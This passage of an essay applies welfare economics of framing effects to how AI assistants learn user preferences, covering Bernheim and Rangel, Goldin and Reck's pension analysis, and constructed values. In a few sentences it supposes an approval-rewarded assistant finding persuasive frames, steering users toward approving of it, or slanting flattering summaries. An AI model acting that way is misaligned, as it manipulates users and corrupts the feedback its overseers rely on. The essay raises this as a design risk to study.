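Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking contains no cycles, so nobody can use it as a money pump. But the proof requires the person's choices from every finite combination of options. An observer who saw only the three pairs in the example would rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. RLHF usually collects only choices between pairs. Ten options make 45 pairs but 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a developer would have to predict most of the choices with a model.

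The method also requires separating the options from the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what changes when someone else makes the decision. A red car is still red if a planner chooses it for you, so its colour is part of the option. The wording of the question and the moment of choosing belong to the act of choosing, so they are part of the frame. This test suits an AI that decides on someone's behalf. Bernheim and Rangel accept, however, that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

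The method's main attraction is that it never overrules the person's choices. If she would choose an option from a menu under some frame, nothing else on that menu ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property ranks more pairs of options. But when her choices conflict badly, it may rank very few.

### Which choices can an analyst discard?

One remedy is to discard choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who get hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the road. Such a visitor hasn't noticed the traffic coming from her right, so an analyst can ignore her choice to step out without questioning her aims.

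In most conflicts between frames, the person choosing hasn't missed an obvious fact, such as an oncoming bus. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three tests for identifying choices that an analyst should distrust, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. It applied them to the habit of turning down small gambles with favourable odds and to the common ratio effect, a relative of Allais's puzzle. In the common ratio effect, people switch to the riskier of two bets when the chance of winning each one shrinks by the same factor.

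| Reason to distrust a choice | Which choices the test cast doubt on |
|---|---|
| The person misunderstood the problem | Neither habit |
| She had little confidence in her choice | Choices that did not show the habits |
| People show the same pattern in tasks that have a right answer | Choices that showed the habits |

The last two tests therefore err in opposite directions. The test for misunderstanding was more trustworthy, but in tasks with a right answer it missed a substantial share of the choices that people could have improved. Low confidence was hard to interpret because people often reported it when they didn't know how a bet would turn out or found the options about equally good. An assistant that ignored every answer marked "not sure" would probably discard many sound judgments.

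If the assistant instead asks the user which of her answers to trust, her reply is, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, another choice that can also depend on its frame. If it conflicts with her earlier choices, someone has to decide whether it outranks them. Asking her to decide that produces yet another choice, and so on without end. The same regress threatens any plan to use a person's reflective approval to decide how to elicit that approval.

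### Finding the people whom the frame doesn't move

Bernheim and Rangel's method requires the same person's choices under several frames, but a company often sees each user's choices under only one frame. Goldin and Reck's *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018) shows what one choice per person can reveal about a group's preferences.

Suppose that 80% of users choose A when the frame favours A, and 40% choose A when it favours B. The users in the second group who chose A went against the frame, so they would presumably have chosen A under the other frame too. Likewise, the 20% who chose B in the first group would have chosen B in the second. If the two groups are alike, all users fall into three types:

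- 40% choose A under both frames.
- 20% choose B under both frames.
- 40% choose whichever option the frame favours.

Among users with consistent choices, the share who want A is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or two thirds. This calculation relies on four assumptions:

1. The frame doesn't change which option a person prefers.
2. Which frame a person sees is unrelated to her preferences and to how easily frames influence her.
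3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. The frame never pushes anyone towards the option it disfavours.

The first assumption fails if the frame carries useful information. The third fails if people make the same mistake under both frames, for example because they don't know that the assistant has been declining invitations from relatives. The fourth fails if some users reject whatever a company recommends. If 10% of users did this, the same figures would mean that 30% consistently want A, 10% consistently want B and 50% follow the frame.

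Even if all four assumptions hold, the preferences of users who follow the frame remain unknown. They choose A when the frame favours A and B when it favours B, so their choices would be the same whether they all preferred A or all preferred B. The share of all users who prefer A could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to between 20% and 100%.

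The method reveals more about some individuals than others. Under these assumptions, a user who chooses A when the frame favours B certainly wants A, but only half of those who choose A when the frame favours A are known to want it. A company that uses its settings page to learn what users want should therefore give more weight to people who change a setting than to people who leave it alone.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to the company pension plan that Madrian and Shea had studied. When employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 85.9% took part. So 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of these wanted to join. To go further, Goldin and Reck had to make an assumption about those who followed the default:

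| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who wanted to join | Share of all employees who wanted to join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They resemble consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 71% | 75% |
| They followed it because they had less at stake | 56% | 69% |

Each row uses the same data, so the difference between 71% and 56% comes entirely from a theory of why people follow defaults. Goldin and Reck can reasonably conclude that most employees probably wanted to join, but they can conclude much less about the people whose behaviour the default determined.

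They also suggest a way to learn about some of these people. A company could make deciding easier for a random half of its users, perhaps with a simpler form, and see what people choose when they stop following the frame. In an invented example about sharing data with an internet company, 53% of the customers who resist the default from the start want to share their data, but only 25% of those who begin to resist it when deciding becomes easier do. Real differences could be just as large. But someone who thinks about data sharing for the first time because the form is simpler may be forming a preference then, and this method can't show whether the preference is new or was already there.

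### Is there a rational agent inside?

Goldin and Reck assume that everyone prefers one of the two options, including people who always follow the frame. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden question this kind of assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticize "preference purification", which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen had she reasoned correctly. For example, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who advocate nudges, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

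Infante and colleagues argue that this view treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's errors, but nobody explains how the agent inside thinks or why it would have a preference on every question. In one mug experiment, the median price was $7.12 among owners and $3.12 among people choosing between a mug and cash. Ownership hardly justifies the gap, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and we might not be able to tell even with better reasoning.

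They make an exception for some mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to find the cheapest. It is reasonable to assume that these customers want to pay less, because the prices give an objective ranking. An apple and a Mars bar have no such ranking. In another study they cite, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one late in the afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. The workers knew both snacks well, so no missing fact would have settled which one they "really" wanted.

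This objection doesn't affect Bernheim and Rangel's basic method. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later paper by Bernheim, explains that their criterion respects choices directly and needs no unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind them. If the same person valued the mug at $7.12 as an owner and $3.12 as a chooser, Bernheim and Rangel would say only that the mug and $5 are unranked. Discarding one of her answers would require them to say more, but they recommend discarding an answer when she has misunderstood her options. The energy tariffs are closer to that case.

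Goldin and Reck's work depends more on people having a preference, but only for the people who follow the frame. If these people have none, the 71% and the 56% are estimates of something that doesn't exist. The result for consistent people still stands, and Goldin and Reck say that anyone who thinks inconsistent people lack a relevant preference can use that result alone.

Another reply defends purification itself. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that purified preferences can be understood in terms of structural rationality, without imagining an inner agent who does the reasoning, and discusses two challenges this account still faces. Removing the inner agent makes purification less mysterious, but an AI would still need to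 know which coherent set of preferences to aim for. A person can resolve a conflict between two answers by changing either one, and in the reconciliation experiments people often left such conflicts alone.

Infante and colleagues also acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the writers they had criticised, doesn't fully endorse the approach, so the dispute is partly about who holds the view. For an AI designer, the important question is what to do about the 40% who follow the frame. Better methods might find a hidden preference if these people have one, but if they don't, a system that reports one has made it up.

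### Acting only on frame-robust judgments

The most cautious option is for an AI to act without asking only when a person's judgment stays the same however the question is framed, and to leave everything else to her. An assistant that did this would keep the doctor's appointment and would not decline every lunch, but it would ask how many lunches to accept. This is less demanding than Carroll and colleagues' test of "unambiguous desirability", because her judgment has to hold only across different ways of asking her as she is now, not across every person she might become.

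To apply it to one person, the AI has to ask her the same thing in several ways, and chance can make the results misleading. Suppose that someone with no opinion gives a random yes or no each time, while someone with a firm view misreports it 8% of the time. If the answers are independent, the chance that a person gives the same answer every time is:

| Number of ways of asking | No opinion | Firm view |
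|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 85% |
| 3 | 25% | 78% |
| 5 | 6% | 66% |

After two questions, half of the people with no opinion look as if they have a robust judgment. Five questions remove most of these false positives, but a third of the people with firm views fail the test because of a slip. A designer could accept four matching answers out of five, but would then mistake more non-attitudes for judgments. Real answers also aren't independent, since a person may remember her first answer and repeat it. Spacing the questions over weeks would make her less likely to remember, but would give her more time to change her mind.

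A judgment is also frame-robust only to the frames that someone has tested. A user might approve of the assistant's decisions under every tested wording because none of the wordings mentions that the assistant turned down her sister. A designer who tests two wordings learns little about how she would respond if she had to name a price or switch off a preset option. An assistant rewarded for approval during training may also discover persuasive frames that the designer never thought to test, so a judgment that was robust last year may need testing again.

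If the assistant leaves the remaining questions to the person, it needs a fallback for when she doesn't answer. Experiments on defaults suggest that this fallback will decide many cases, so it should be easy to undo. For instance, provisionally accepting a lunch invitation does less harm than declining it if she turns out to care. The fallback still isn't neutral, but being easy to undo limits the harm from a wrong guess.

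Goldin and Reck's pension analysis is a group version of this approach, and it needed only one choice from each employee. In AI training, the simulations by Ghafouri and colleagues came close to it, but they selected consistent raters rather than consistent judgments, and a rater who is inconsistent about greetings may still be consistent about threats.

### Learning how the answers vary

An AI could learn to predict answers that depend on the frame instead of discarding them. It would store the user's likely answer under each way of asking instead of a single score. An average loses this information. Suppose half the questions use each wording. Then 60% of answers will favour A if 60% of users always want A, but also if, as in the example above, 40% always want A and 40% follow the frame. A developer who records the wording can tell these two cases apart.

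However, a distribution of answers doesn't determine what the AI should do. It could follow the most common answer across frames, but which answer is most common depends on which frames it includes. If three of the four wordings in its data mention saving time, it will conclude that the user wants one lunch a week. If someone adds five wordings about seeing colleagues, it will accept every invitation, even though the user hasn't changed. Weighting the frames by how often people meet them in ordinary life seems more principled, but on a company's own platform, the company decides how often users see each one.

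Giving every frame equal weight isn't neutral either. Goldin and Reck point out that splitting a referendum evenly between two wordings moves the result towards 50%, which can matter when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 50% of voters always say yes, 20% always say no and 30% follow the wording. The proposal gets 80% under one wording and 50% under the other, averaging 65%. It falls short of a two-thirds majority, even though 71% of the voters with a consistent view support it.

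A distribution is more useful for deciding when to act than for deciding what to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representing incomplete preferences with ranges of value, for which formal methods already exist. On a ten-point scale, keeping the doctor's appointment might be worth between 9 and 10 to the user and cancelling it between 0 and 1, so the assistant can safely keep it. If accepting all lunches is worth between 4 and 8 and accepting one a week between 5 and 7, the assistant should ask her. Used this way, the distribution helps the AI find frame-robust judgments, but which judgments it finds still depends on which frames someone has tested.

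A developer could also use two reward models together, one trained on scores and one on choices, like those Bansal and colleagues compared. Disagreement between them would suggest that the preference depends on how people were asked for it.

### Following the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences depend too much on context, and change too much, to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They think such an assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and a system with a narrower job should meet the standards of that job. In their view, the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

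Human roles show why this might work. A good secretary doesn't need a complete theory of what her employer wants. She keeps medical appointments, reports accurately what she has declined, checks before turning away someone who may be important, and doesn't slant her reports to win praise. For the Friday summary, these standards would presumably rule out the two one-sided headlines and favour a report that the assistant declined four lunches with colleagues, which freed four hours.

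This gives a designer something to aim for even if the user has no settled view about lunches. It also changes what to ask human raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers confuse judgments about a particular norm with all-things-considered preferences. Asking whether a summary leaves out anything important is more precise than asking which of two summaries the rater likes better, and it gives a flattering answer less of an advantage.

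Framing can still affect answers to narrower questions. The PluriHarms raters judged a single norm, harmfulness, yet their average scores for the two reactor requests differed. The people who negotiate a standard can also be swayed, for instance by whether the chair asks what to "allow" or "forbid". But they have more time than a user answering a pop-up and can hear both descriptions, and critics can challenge the wording in public before anyone adopts it.

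Roles also leave many decisions open. The ideal of a good assistant may require asking the user about lunches, but it doesn't determine the answer. Standards detailed enough to settle such questions would start to impose other people's views on her life. Role-based standards are therefore much better suited to governing how an AI treats an open question than to answering it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present all this as a research agenda and say they don't aim to give a decisive argument for any one claim. Parts of the idea are already in use, for example in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. But the company wrote that document, so it is better evidence about whether a model can follow written standards than about whether all the people affected could agree on them.

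### Helping people build a judgment

The remaining option is to accept that asking helps create the answer, and to ask carefully and openly. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, proposed this for surveys that ask people what they would pay for something no market sells, such as cleaner air or a protected wetland. They argue that people care about such things but don't have a price in mind, so the survey creates one. They therefore think survey designers should work as architects, who build "a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

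Gregory and colleagues support this with an experiment in which people compared the seriousness of a death from each of 34 causes with a standard loss to society. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol 0.91 times as serious as the standard, and the second rated it 0.89 times as serious. Taken literally, these ratings imply that one group valued such a death at $910,000 and the other at $8,900. Yet the groups' ratings of the causes were very similar (a correlation of .94). Gregory and colleagues accept that other explanations are possible, but the result fits their view that people can have orderly values without a price for them.

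An architect therefore shouldn't begin by demanding a total. Gregory and colleagues want designers to find out which aspects of a decision matter to people and help them consider the trade-offs. They recommend multi-attribute utility theory, which has people rate options on each aspect separately, give each aspect a weight, and combine the results. The assistant could do this for lunches with two aspects, using the user's own ratings out of ten:

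| | Time for focused work | Contact with colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One lunch a week | 8 | 3 |
| All lunches | 4 | 8 |

If focused work gets a weight of w and contact gets 1 − w, one lunch a week is better when

8w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 8(1 − w),

which is true when w is greater than 5/9. The assistant doesn't have to pretend to know w. It can tell her that one lunch a week makes sense if focused work matters to her at least a quarter more than contact does, and that accepting every lunch makes sense otherwise. She then decides knowing what the choice turns on.

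The architect still makes choices that affect the result. If the assistant lists "time for focused work" and "getting home earlier" as separate aspects, the user may give more total weight to saving time than if it lists only one. Some considerations may also need to be left out. Gregory and colleagues note that people would probably pay more or less to restore a habitat depending on who damaged it, although this is legally irrelevant to what the habitat is worth. In court, the law can settle which considerations count, but only the user can settle that for her lunches, and her view of what is relevant may depend on how the assistant raises it.

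Slovic discusses the same problem in medicine. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that if a doctor helps to create a patient's preferences by explaining the options, "shared decision making" can't just mean informing the patient and then doing what she wants. The doctor should help her construct a preference consciously and without dominating her. MacLean offered no simple rules for this but thought it required more conversation than usual. Slovic adds that a patient who has worked out a strong rationale for her decision may regret it less. That would benefit her, but it also means that a lack of regret can't show that the doctor led her to the right decision.

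Domination by an AI is a more serious risk if developers reward the AI using the same judgment it helps the user form, because the AI then has an incentive to steer the user toward approving of it. A developer could reduce the problem by having a separate system guide the conversation, provided that system gains nothing from the user's approval of the assistant. The user should also be able to see and change which aspects of the question the system included, and to reopen the question later.

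The dialogue system in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* already works roughly like this. Researchers could randomize which consideration comes first to test how much such a dialogue constructs users' preferences. If the order changed the weights users settled on, the system should tell them before acting on their answers.
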